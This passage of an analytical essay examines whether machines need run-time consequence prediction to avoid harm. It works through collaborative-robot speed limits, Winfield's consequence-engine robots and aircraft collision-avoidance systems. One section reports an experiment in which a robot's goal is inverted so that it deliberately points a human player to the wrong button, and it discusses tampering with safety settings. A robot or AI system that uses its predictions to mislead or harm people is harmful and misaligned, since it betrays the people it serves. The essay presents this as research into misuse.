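For a clamped hand, the 140-newton limit applies and the permitted speed halves to 0.13 m/s, roughly a tenth of walking pace. The arm can move much faster if the hand can recoil. For example, if the hand behaves like a free mass of 1 kg, the reduced mass $\mu$ falls to 0.94 kg and the 280-newton limit permits about 1.06 m/s. An engineer who moves the bench so that the arm cannot trap a hand can therefore run the arm several times faster.

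The formula is approximate and can set the speed limit too low or too high. After measuring 2,250 collisions with three robots, Svarny and colleagues found that in some set-ups an arm could move up to four times faster than the formula allows and still stay within the force limits. Zanella and colleagues show that in some postures an arm's effective mass in a collision is greater than the estimate obtained by halving the moving mass. They also argue that the specification may underestimate the risk of clamping, because it lowers the permitted force but still treats the body part as free to move.

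Integrators therefore have to test the finished installation. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition requires them to measure contact forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not. Integrators take these measurements with an instrument whose spring and padding imitate the relevant body part.

### What the controller does with the limit

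The integrator enters the limits as settings of a safety function, which stops the arm if it exceeds them. One of the UR10e's presets caps the tool at 0.75 m/s and 120 newtons, so the integrator in the example would still have to choose a much lower speed. Some arms also react to contact. The KUKA iiwa has torque sensors in its joints and can stop when it meets too much resistance, but only after the collision has begun. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition also requires checksums that reveal whether anyone has altered the settings.

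Before the robot runs, engineers estimate how much pressure would hurt a person's hand if the arm pressed it against a bench, and they use that estimate to set a speed limit. The controller stores this limit and compares the arm's speed with it many times a second, but it never calculates what a collision would do to anybody.

This simplicity makes robots much slower. For another arm, the Franka Emika Panda, Zanella and colleagues calculate average limits of 2.2 m/s for a bump against a free hand and 0.22 m/s for one against a face. If the arm can't detect which body part it might hit, engineers have to use the limit for the face. If clamping is also possible and they use the simple estimate of mass, the limit falls to 0.10 m/s. With reliable tracking of people, the same arm could often move more than ten times as fast within the same pain limits. Most factories don't attempt this, partly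 because the tracking technology is immature and partly because small firms prefer simpler equipment.

Here, the main benefit of run-time information is productivity, since a slow arm with fixed limits can be as gentle as a fast one that tracks people. Some roboticists nevertheless sound closer to Wallach and Allen. Zanella and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Haddadin and others titled "A truly safely moving robot has to know what injury it may cause".

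### Keeping a distance instead

Speed and separation monitoring needs no pain limits, because the arm has to stop before contact. Engineers calculate a *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance they can allow between a person and a moving part. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the arm has stopped.
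- $S_r$ is how far the arm travels before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking.
- $C$ is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the separation needed for an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and brakes in another 100. It assumes the person moves at 1.6 m/s, the figure engineers use when nothing measures the person's speed. The result is 0.236 metres, before adding $C$ and $Z_d$. That total assumes a braking distance of 5 cm, which seems optimistic. An arm that slowed evenly from 5 m/s in a tenth of a second would travel 25 cm, raising the total to about 0.44 metres, and the controller would enforce either total in the same way.

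*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot's arm. The scanner needs to detect only that something is there. The arm slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one.

Engineers can also combine the two methods. In the laboratory, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues used a camera to locate a worker's head and limbs. In their best arrangement, the arm ran at full speed until any body part came near, then slowed to a speed at which contact was permissible. It stopped only for the head. They note that the camera system lacked the safety certification a factory would need.

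The separation formula is a small prediction, since it estimates where the person and the arm could be by the time the arm stops. Engineers can calculate the distance once, for the worst case, and store it. ISO also allows the distance to vary, and a controller that recalculates it from the current speeds makes the prediction while the robot runs. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes research controllers that go further, continuously calculating every position the arm and nearby people could reach, which lets the arm keep working with a person about 20 cm away. They predict possible contact but not how much it would hurt.

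### What the injury figures can establish

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator. Manufacturing accounted for 355 of them. The yearly totals ranged from 27 to 49, although the paper dates the lowest to 2007, which is before the period it covers.

These figures show that factory robots still hurt people, but they cover robot-related work in general. To judge contact limits, researchers would need the number of injuries per hour worked near arms that use them and a comparable rate for fenced robots, and the total provides neither. The evidence for contact limits therefore comes mainly from experiments in which volunteers reported when pressure hurt and instruments measured the force an arm exerts at a given speed. These experiments are good evidence about the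 collisions that engineers tested, but they can't show how often workers have collisions that nobody considered.

### What breaks the arrangement

A sharp tool is the simplest case in which a force limit fails to protect people, because the same force on a smaller area produces a higher pressure. DGUV (2019), the German accident insurers' association, describes a curve on which the permitted force for small contacts rises in proportion to their area. The permitted speed changes in the same proportion. If 0.26 m/s is acceptable for a blunt contact of one square centimetre, the limit for a screwdriver tip with a twentieth of that area would be about 0.013 m/s, which is too slow for most work.

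*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes German Aerospace Center tests in which a lightweight arm held tools such as a knife or a screwdriver. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, which makes the UR10e, asked in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a job would be acceptable if a force-limited robot handled a knife. Partly for such reasons, ISO no longer calls robots collaborative. Only an application, which includes the tool, the workpiece and the program, can qualify.

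A change of task can be harder to notice. If the UR10e from the worked example starts carrying 12.5 kg parts, its effective mass rises from 15 to 27.5 kg, and at the old limit of 0.13 m/s it would press on a clamped hand with roughly 190 newtons instead of 140. Neither the speed monitor nor the checksum would report a fault, because nobody changed the setting. The integrator has to recognise that the new load requires a new calculation. Hartmann and colleagues note that, under the 2025 edition, a risk assessment must also cover changes to the application.

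A worker who kneels to pick up a screw may also put her face where the engineers expected only hands, and a speed that is painless for a hand could injure her. The new edition requires a specific assessment of contact with the head, so a careful integrator might foresee this. But ISO covers misuse only under specified conditions that the integrator could reasonably foresee. Just as a lift door's sensor can detect an obstruction that nobody listed, a separation monitor would protect the kneeling worker better, provided she was still within its view.

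### Is the arm a counterexample?

If the arm bumps a worker's hand at the permitted speed, the worker should feel no more than the beginning of pain, even though the arm did not predict the bump. If Wallach and Allen's claim requires prediction at run time, the arm is a counterexample, because it prevents harm without such prediction.

One objection is that the arm only stays within a limit rather than minimising harm. If it were about to hit someone and could turn from their face towards their shoulder, it wouldn't compare the two. This is true, but when the arm moves slowly enough that even a hit to the face is painless, there is very little harm left to minimise. The objection matters more for machines that have to move fast or carry dangerous loads.

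A second defence is that the machine contains the engineers' knowledge in the form of the stored limit. But the manufacturer might have chosen the same 0.13 m/s to protect the gearbox. The controller would then store and use the number in the same way, so it is hard to see how it could be cognisant of injured hands in one case and worn gears in the other. One could reply that the number's history gives it its meaning, but by that reasoning a mower guard would be cognisant of injuries too.

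An engineer who knows why the limit is 0.13 m/s will change it when she sees a knife in the gripper. The arm won't, because it has only the limit and not the reason for it. The designer represented the consequences of the arm's actions when setting the limit, and somebody has to do so again whenever the job changes.

The arm therefore shows that not every machine needs a run-time model of consequences to keep harm very low. It is weaker evidence about the multipurpose machines that Wallach and Allen had in mind, because an arm repeating a programmed movement has little autonomy. The ISO standard also applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and allow only working adults near the robot. It does not cover household products, medical robots or service robots in places open to the public.

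## A laboratory robot that simulates its next actions

Winfield and colleagues built a small wheeled robot that predicts what a collision would do to others. An industrial arm can keep to a speed limit without making such predictions. The researchers quote Wallach and Allen's claim and present their robot as a first attempt at the kind of machine it describes. The robot's predictive component, which they call a *consequence engine*, is an explicit consequence model even on the strictest reading of the claim.

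Winfield (2014) also argued in *Robots with Internal Models* that engineers may be unable to make autonomous robots safe and ethical without internal models. Experiments can show that such a model works in a laboratory, but to support this stronger claim they would also have to show that simpler methods fail.

### How the consequence engine works

The robot is an e-puck, a small teaching robot with a top speed of about 10 cm per second. Its ordinary controller drives it towards a goal and uses infrared sensors to steer around nearby obstacles. The consequence engine runs alongside this controller and goes through the following steps twice a second:

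1. A tracking system supplies the current positions and headings of all the robots.
2. The engine copies these into a simulator, which also contains a map of the arena and the robots' control programs.
3. For each action the robot could take next, the simulator works out where every robot would go over the next ten seconds.
4. An evaluator scores how dangerous each result would be for the robot and for the others.
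5. The engine passes the scores to the controller, which rejects the dangerous actions and takes the best of the rest.

The engine then discards its forecasts and starts again from the new positions. The robot can still drive with the engine switched off, but it has no forecasts to guide it.

The last step can work in several ways. *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) describes an engine that receives the full list of actions and returns only the safe ones. In a later version, the engine subtracts a penalty from the score of each dangerous action, large enough that the action cannot outscore an available safe one.

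The speed of the simulator limits how many actions the engine can consider. It runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds of movement. If each forecast covers ten seconds, the number of actions is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 600}{10} = 30.$$

An engine that simulated 30 seconds ahead could compare only ten actions. Most of the actions are instructions to drive to a particular point on a grid around the hole and the goal.

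Winfield's *On internal models consequence engines and Popperian creatures* gives the e-puck as an example of what Dennett calls a Popperian creature. Such a creature can try out an action internally and reject it, whereas a simpler one has to perform the action and survive the result.

### Choosing a collision

Suppose a person is about to walk into a hole and a robot is close enough to intervene. Winfield and colleagues consider four actions the robot could take and score each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision scoring 4.

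| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person. Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot turns right, the action that scores 4. A robot that considered only its own safety would have stood still or turned left.

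Adding the two scores would lead to the same choice, since ahead right has the lowest total, 8. But if the collision were bad enough to score 7 for the robot, the total would rise to 11, and a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall. The rule gives the person absolute priority, so a robot that followed it would still collide with them.

This is close to the formula for the least harmful action, with two simplifications. The engine makes one forecast for each action, so it doesn't weigh several possible outcomes by their probabilities. The simulator also predicts only events, such as the person reaching the hole, and not injuries. The designers decided beforehand that a fall counts as 10 and a bump as 4. Even this robot therefore combines run-time prediction with stored consequence values, and if the designers had misjudged how badly a bump could hurt a frail person, the engine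 could not correct the error.

### Rescuing one robot, then two

Winfield and colleagues ran the experiments in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second e-puck stood in for the person. It drove straight ahead, could not sense the hole and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle.

The rescuer first ran alone, with a goal placed so that the direct route crossed the hole. It went round the hole every time. When the stand-in was added, the rescuer set off towards its goal, but turned and drove into the stand-in's path when the engine predicted that the stand-in would fall. The near miss made the stand-in swerve away from the hole, and the rescuer went on to its goal. This worked in every run, although the paper doesn't report how many runs there were.

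The task was easier than rescuing a person because the rescuer's simulator contained the stand-in's control program, so it could accurately predict that the stand-in would swerve. A person might instead step around the robot and carry on towards the hole.

Winfield and colleagues also gave the rescuer a higher score for approaching a robot in danger, which they say was not strictly necessary but made the rescuer react much faster. So the designers already knew how to prevent the fall and had put some of that knowledge into the scoring. A robot with the single rule "if something is heading for the hole, drive in front of it" might have done as well in this arena. A simulator could in principle handle many more arrangements of holes and people, but the experiments didn't test this, and the engine's fixed map would not have included a new hole.

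Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, which headed for the hole from the same distance as the first. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved both stand-ins three times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times. So it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs.

In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield explains that the rescuer clearly had time to save one of the two stand-ins. In the videos, it sometimes started towards one, then turned towards the other, and reached neither in time. The engine chooses again every half second and keeps no record of its last choice, so when the two rescues have nearly equal scores, a small change in position can reverse the choice. The successes depended partly on chance, because one stand-in often started slightly earlier or closer, which broke the tie.

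Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the stand-ins because they thought ethicists should decide on it. But the wavering isn't really an ethical problem, because saving either stand-in is better than saving neither. The robot could have tossed a coin and kept to the result.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) write in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* that the obvious remedy, remembering the first decision and sticking to it, is "just as bad". That seems too pessimistic for this experiment, where commitment would probably have saved at least one stand-in more often. The objection is stronger in general, since a robot that never revised its choice might keep driving towards someone who had already stopped. Designers could instead let the robot switch only when the alternative is clearly better.

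### Humanoid robots and conflicting orders

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used such a margin with two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. One NAO stood in for a person. About once a second, an engine in the other evaluated at most five actions: walking to either of two marked places or to one of three points on the stand-in's predicted path. To predict this path, the engine measured the angle between the stand-in's gaze and each marked place, and took the place with the smaller angle as the destination.

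One of the places was dangerous. The robot scored safety by the distance at which each robot would end up from it, and ranked its aims in the order of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Protecting a human comes first, then obeying orders, then protecting itself. Vanderelst and Winfield tested this order in four experiments, using the same program throughout:

- With no order and nobody at risk, the robot abandoned a goal at the dangerous place and went to the safe one.
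- When the stand-in ordered it to the dangerous place, it went there.
- When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot intercepted it, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the stand-in.
- When the stand-in had also ordered it to go elsewhere, it intercepted the stand-in first and carried out the order afterwards.

These results show that a designer can rank several aims and have a robot apply the ranking to its forecasts. They are weaker evidence of how well the forecasts would work with people. The stand-in walked in a straight line at about 3 cm per second and always stopped when the robot came within half a metre. The robot could walk at about 8 cm per second, so it usually had plenty of time to get in front.

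The margin didn't stop the robot from wavering either. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". He reports five trials in which two stand-ins walked towards danger at the same time. In three of them, the robot set off towards one and then switched to the other.

### The corridor experiment

The rescue trials did not compare the robot with one that lacked the engine. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) made that comparison in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, using a corridor 2.2 metres long and a metre wide. An e-puck had to drive from one end to the other while five others moved in random directions, like people looking at their phones. The researchers ran each trial twice from the same starting conditions, once with the engine and once with only infrared obstacle avoidance. They counted the robot as unsafe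 whenever another robot was within 22 cm of it.

| Average per crossing | Obstacle avoidance only | With consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots (54 pairs of runs): time unsafe | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Real robots: time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Real robots: distance | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Simulated robots (88 pairs of runs): time unsafe | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Simulated robots: time taken | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
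| Simulated robots: distance | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

With the engine, the real robot took 61 per cent longer to cross and drove 37 per cent further. The longer crossing time explains little of the improvement in the unsafe percentage, though it would lower that percentage even if the number of unsafe seconds stayed the same. Judging by the averages, the robot spent about five seconds of each crossing too close to another robot without the engine, and well under one second with it.

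Winfield later wrote that the likelihood of another robot coming too close "falls to zero". That is nearly true of the simulated robots, but the real ones were still unsafe 2 per cent of the time.

The engine clearly helped the robot keep its distance, but the comparison favours it. That robot was instructed to stay 22 cm away and had an overhead tracking system that located everyone in the corridor, while the simpler robot had no such instruction and its infrared sensors had a range of only a few centimetres. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information and a different target. Isolating the benefit of simulation would require testing a robot that used the same tracking system but followed a simple rule, such as turning away from anything within 30 cm. The separation monitors on factory arms follow a similar rule.

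The experiment did not measure harm. Blum and colleagues say that obstacle avoidance prevented collisions even without the engine, so the difference was in how often the robots came close to each other. Close approaches matter when a person could stumble or change direction suddenly, but nobody can convert these percentages into a number of injuries.

The robot used the same engine to protect another robot in the rescue trials and to protect itself in the corridor. The designers had to change only what the engine scored, which gives some support to critics who prefer the name "safety plus".

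### What the proofs cover

Trials show what happened in particular runs. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking to seek a guarantee for every possible run of the engine. A model checker is a program that explores every way another program could execute and tests whether a logical statement holds in each case.

This is practical only if the number of possible states is finite. Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the engine in another programming language and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The simulated robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two simulated humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

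Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because although one human never did, the other fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent. At the start, neither human was in danger, so the robot moved to a far corner that brought it closer to its goal. By the time it could detect that the second human was in danger, the hole lay between them. They did prove the weaker statement that a human never fell in if the robot had registered the danger and had a safe path to that human.

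They then tested the engine without any arena. They gave it four abstract actions and let the model checker attach any combination of four bad outcomes to each: the human fell into the hole, the robot fell into the hole, the human was in a collision, or the robot was in a collision. Each action had 16 possible combinations, so there were $16^4 = 65{,}536$ cases. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the other actions.

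Dennis and colleagues' version also closes a gap in the original rule. Suppose the person in the table is not heading for the hole. Turning right would still cause a collision, but the other three actions would leave the person safe, so the person's scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because these scores differ, the original rule permits all three actions that score 0, including "ahead", which sends the robot into the hole. Dennis and colleagues' engine first keeps the actions that are best for the person, then chooses from those the ones best for the robot, so it also rejects "ahead".

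The proof establishes that the engine ranks predicted outcomes as its designers intended, but not that the predictions are correct. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot can be only as good as its simulator. The proof also doesn't cover the program that ran on the e-pucks, which added weighted scores instead of applying the priorities one at a time. Someone still has to decide whether the priorities are right. A safety case for a real robot would need separate evidence on each of these points.

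### Seeing, looking ahead and predicting other people

Overhead cameras tracked reflective markers on each robot, and the designers supplied the position of the hole, so none of these robots had to perceive danger for itself. Blum and colleagues expect that a robot would have difficulty doing this with its own sensors, partly because image processing would compete with the simulator for computing power.

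The forecasts also become less accurate the further they extend. Blum and colleagues recorded six robots for about eight minutes, compared their movements with the simulator's predictions, and found that the typical error grew steadily beyond very short times. They attribute most of this to the tracking system, whose coordinates had rotated by about three degrees relative to the arena. The engine reduces the error by starting a new forecast every half second, so its predictions improve as two robots approach each other. In the table, the simulated robot, whose world behaved just as its engine predicted, was unsafe for only 0.3 per cent of the time, which gives a rough idea of how much the remaining errors matter.

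With a short forecast, the engine can detect a danger too late to respond. But if it looks far enough ahead in a crowded corridor, almost every action eventually leads to a close approach, so it has no safe action to recommend. Blum and colleagues varied the length of each action's forecast between 7.5 and 15 seconds, shortening it after the engine found a danger and lengthening it when the way was clear.

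The engine also assumes that the robot will continue with the same action for the whole forecast. In reality, the robot can choose again every half second. A complete search would need to consider sequences of 20 choices over ten seconds, and with 30 options each time there are

$$30^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{29}$$

such sequences. No computer could simulate them all, so designers have to leave most of them out. Dennis and colleagues' engine had a similar weakness. It examined one move at a time and could not recognise that a harmless first move would leave it with no good options later.

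People are much harder to predict than the stand-ins, which were the same kind of robot as the rescuer and ran programs that its simulator contained. Winfield gave two robots an engine each and sent them towards each other. Each engine simulated the other robot going straight. In four of five runs the robots passed without difficulty, but in the other they turned into each other's path and had to manoeuvre to get by, as pedestrians sometimes do. Each forecast was wrong because the other robot was also making forecasts, and a person who noticed a robot coming would cause the same problem.

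### Reversing the engine

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested the effect of changing the purpose of the forecasts. They imagined a robot helping its owner at a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. In the laboratory version, two NAO robots faced two large buttons, one that earned a reward and one that earned a penalty. The first robot played the human and had no information about which button was which. The second had that information and could walk to either button, point to either or do nothing. Its engine worked on the assumption that the human would go wherever the second robot pointed.

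For each action, the engine predicted where both would end up and calculated a score for each of them,

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}},$$

where $d$ is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away from it. Let $q_h$ be the human's score and $q_r$ the robot's. Vanderelst and Winfield then made three robots by changing a single line, which determined the value that the engine maximised:

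- The ethical robot maximised $q_h$.
- The competitive robot maximised $q_r$.
- The aggressive robot maximised $-q_h$.

When the human was walking towards the wrong button, $q_h$ would be 0.08 if the robot did nothing and almost 1 if it pointed to the right button, so the ethical robot pointed to the right button. The aggressive robot scored these outcomes as −0.08 and almost −1, so it did nothing. When the human was walking towards the right button, the aggressive robot pointed to the wrong one. The competitive robot went to the right button itself, whatever the human did.

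The aggressive robot satisfies both parts of Wallach and Allen's condition, yet it selects the harmful actions. They claimed only that cognisance is necessary, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows that nobody can judge a machine's safety from the quality of its predictions alone.

Someone could also tamper with an industrial arm by raising its speed limit. That would make the arm more dangerous to anyone in its way, but it would not look for people to hit, whereas the aggressive robot used its forecasts to find the action that would leave the human worst off. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making a robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if they don't match, much as a checksum reveals altered settings on an arm. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires regulation and legislation.

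The experiment is less convincing as evidence that building ethical robots makes harmful ones easier to build. A robot that already has the right answer can mislead a player by following the rule "always point to the wrong button", which needs no consequence engine. The worry is more serious for a robot with a detailed model of its owner's habits and weaknesses, because a simple rule could not do the same damage.

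Winfield concluded in *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* that people should try to build ethical robots because the benefits far outweighed the hazards, but he withdrew this conclusion after the reversal experiments. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he argues that unscrupulous people might compromise a robot's ethics, and that even strong governance leaves this risk too great for machines such as driverless cars. By the time of a talk at Cranfield University in June 2025, he thought that engineers could build ethical robots but probably shouldn't. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) adds that no ethical robots are in use in the real world and that none are likely to be for some years.

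If he is right about the risk, a designer who wants to minimise harm has to count the harm that other people could do with the machine, and may do better to leave out the consequence engine. Leaving it out is practical for a robot museum guide, which can move slowly and stop when somebody comes near. It is harder for a car, which has to predict other road users' movements to drive among them. The car's designers can leave out the ethical scoring, but they would still have to protect the predictor from anyone trying to use it to cause a crash.

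## Aircraft that avoid collisions: predictions stored in advance and made in flight

Aircraft have carried collision predictors for decades, so there is evidence about them from outside the laboratory. Two American systems make their predictions at different times. ACAS X, which warns pilots of other aircraft, looks up values that engineers computed before the flight. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, predicts the jet's path during the flight.

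### The older system predicts in flight

Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people, and the US Congress then required airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, now in a version known as TCAS II. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how it chooses a manoeuvre:

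1. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and height from the replies.
2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will pass.
3. If both numbers are small, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.
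4. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough, and a voice in the cockpit announces "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend".

TCAS II has an explicit consequence model, because it predicts the result of each manoeuvre before recommending one. But it makes only one prediction per manoeuvre and assumes that pilots comply. In 2002, as two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that TCAS could have prevented the accident by reversing its instruction to the crew who were following it. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, but pilots can depart from the system's assumptions in many other ways.

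### How engineers compute the ACAS X table

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started the ACAS X programme to replace TCAS. Its engineers describe an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts. The states are the possible positions and speeds of the two aircraft, up to 10 million in all. The actions are the instructions the system could give, including none. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each next state after each action, allowing for pilots who react late or not at all. The penalties are very large for a near-collision and small for alerting the pilot, reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb.

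Let $c(s,a)$ be the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The expected cost of the action, assuming that the system chooses as well as possible afterwards, is

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The formula defines each cost in terms of later costs, so the computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. This method, *dynamic programming*, takes account of every possible sequence of events without listing them. This problem has more possible sequences than there are particles in the universe, but the calculation took Kochenderfer and colleagues about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

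In flight, ACAS X estimates the state of the encounter once a second, using probabilities to account for sensor errors. It finds the nearest entries in the table, interpolates between them and selects the action with the lowest expected penalty. It may also adjust the result for factors the table leaves out, such as height above the ground.

### An invented example

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near-collision and 100 for an alert, and that an alert removes nine-tenths of the risk. The real numbers are different.

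| Chance of a near-collision without an alert | Expected cost of staying silent | Expected cost of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 |

The alert carries a smaller penalty than the other option at the higher probability and a larger one at the lower probability. The two penalties are equal when the chance of a near-collision is about 1.1 per cent.

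Now suppose the chance of a collision is 2 per cent. In a few seconds it will either fall to zero, with a probability of 60 per cent, or rise to 5 per cent, with a probability of 40 per cent. A late alert removes only four-fifths of the risk. Alerting immediately has an expected penalty of 120, made up of 100 for the alert and 20 for the remaining risk. If the system waits and the danger rises, a late alert has an expected penalty of 200, made up of 100 for the alert and 100 for the remaining risk, compared with 500 for staying silent. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 200 = 80, so the best action now is to wait.

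The optimised table contains a similar delay, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait and see which ends up higher, partly because an early instruction might send the aircraft the wrong way.

But waiting in the example also doubles the final chance of a near-collision, from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. If alerts carried no penalty, alerting immediately would be the better choice, with an expected penalty of 20 points instead of 40. A system that minimises its expected penalty therefore doesn't necessarily minimise harm, even when its predictions are perfect. The designers have a good reason to penalise alerts, because pilots who hear too many needless ones may stop trusting them. In some situations, more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts concern aircraft that are following normal procedures.

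### Simulated safety and alerts

Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare to compare the two systems by counting collisions. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one per 100 million flight hours. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore ran both systems on simulated encounters and on radar recordings of more than 100,000 real ones. They measured safety by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

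| | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 | −46% |
| Alerts, aircraft intentionally 500 feet apart in height | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Alerts, aircraft intentionally 1,000 feet apart in height | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Alerts, approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

Overall, ACAS X gave 40 per cent fewer alerts. It did worse on parallel approaches because the engineers had not put them into the model, so the table treated two aircraft lining up for neighbouring runways like any other pair flying close together.

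The comparison probably overstates ACAS X's advantage somewhat, because its developers adjusted the system over six rounds, using the same sets of encounters each time to guide the changes. Still, a system with stored values beat one that models manoeuvres in flight, which matters for Wallach and Allen's claim. This doesn't show that storing predictions is better in itself, since ACAS X also has a better model. But working in advance gave the engineers time to account for many possible pilot reactions, whereas TCAS allows for only one.

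### What formal verification found

A simulation tests only the encounters that someone runs. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead worked out the conditions under which each instruction is safe, proved the result using a computer program that checks every step, and compared it with the table. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

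Consider an instruction to climb at a rate of at least $u$. If the aircraft's vertical speed is $v$ and it accelerates upwards at $a$, the lowest path that obeys the instruction has height

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while } t < (u-v)/a, \\[4pt] ut - \dfrac{(u-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

The instruction is safe for another aircraft below this path if, at every moment, the two are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically. For example, an aircraft in level flight that must climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and accelerates at a quarter of *g* needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, or 10.6 if the pilot takes five seconds to react. With that delay, an alert about an aircraft at the same height must come at least 10.6 seconds before the two are within 500 feet horizontally. The full proof is stricter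 because it allows for the pilot climbing or descending sharply before reacting.

Jeannin and colleagues then checked all 648.6 billion combinations of conditions for which the table stores values. Assuming a three-second reaction, they found that in 2.3 per cent of them the table's instruction failed the safety condition when another instruction would have met it. The other 97.7 per cent includes situations that no instruction could resolve, so it is not a success rate.

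In one of the failures, an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute approaches another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Without intervention, they would pass with about 1,000 feet between them. If the pilot follows the table's instruction, "do not climb", the aircraft levels off and the two pass 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the two would meet. The system's developers independently found the same kind of error through simulation and began to correct it.

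Many of the failures were less serious than they looked, because ACAS X gives a new instruction when the first isn't enough. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) allowed for such corrections in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, the number of failures fell from billions to between 32 and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed pilots would react.

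The proofs and the comparison assume that ACAS X has exact positions and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, a follow-up from 2021, partly relaxes these assumptions by letting both pilots make independent decisions. The comparison also covers only the points stored in the table, and between those points interpolation can select an instruction that is not the best one at any neighbouring point. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

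### Does a table of expected costs represent consequences?

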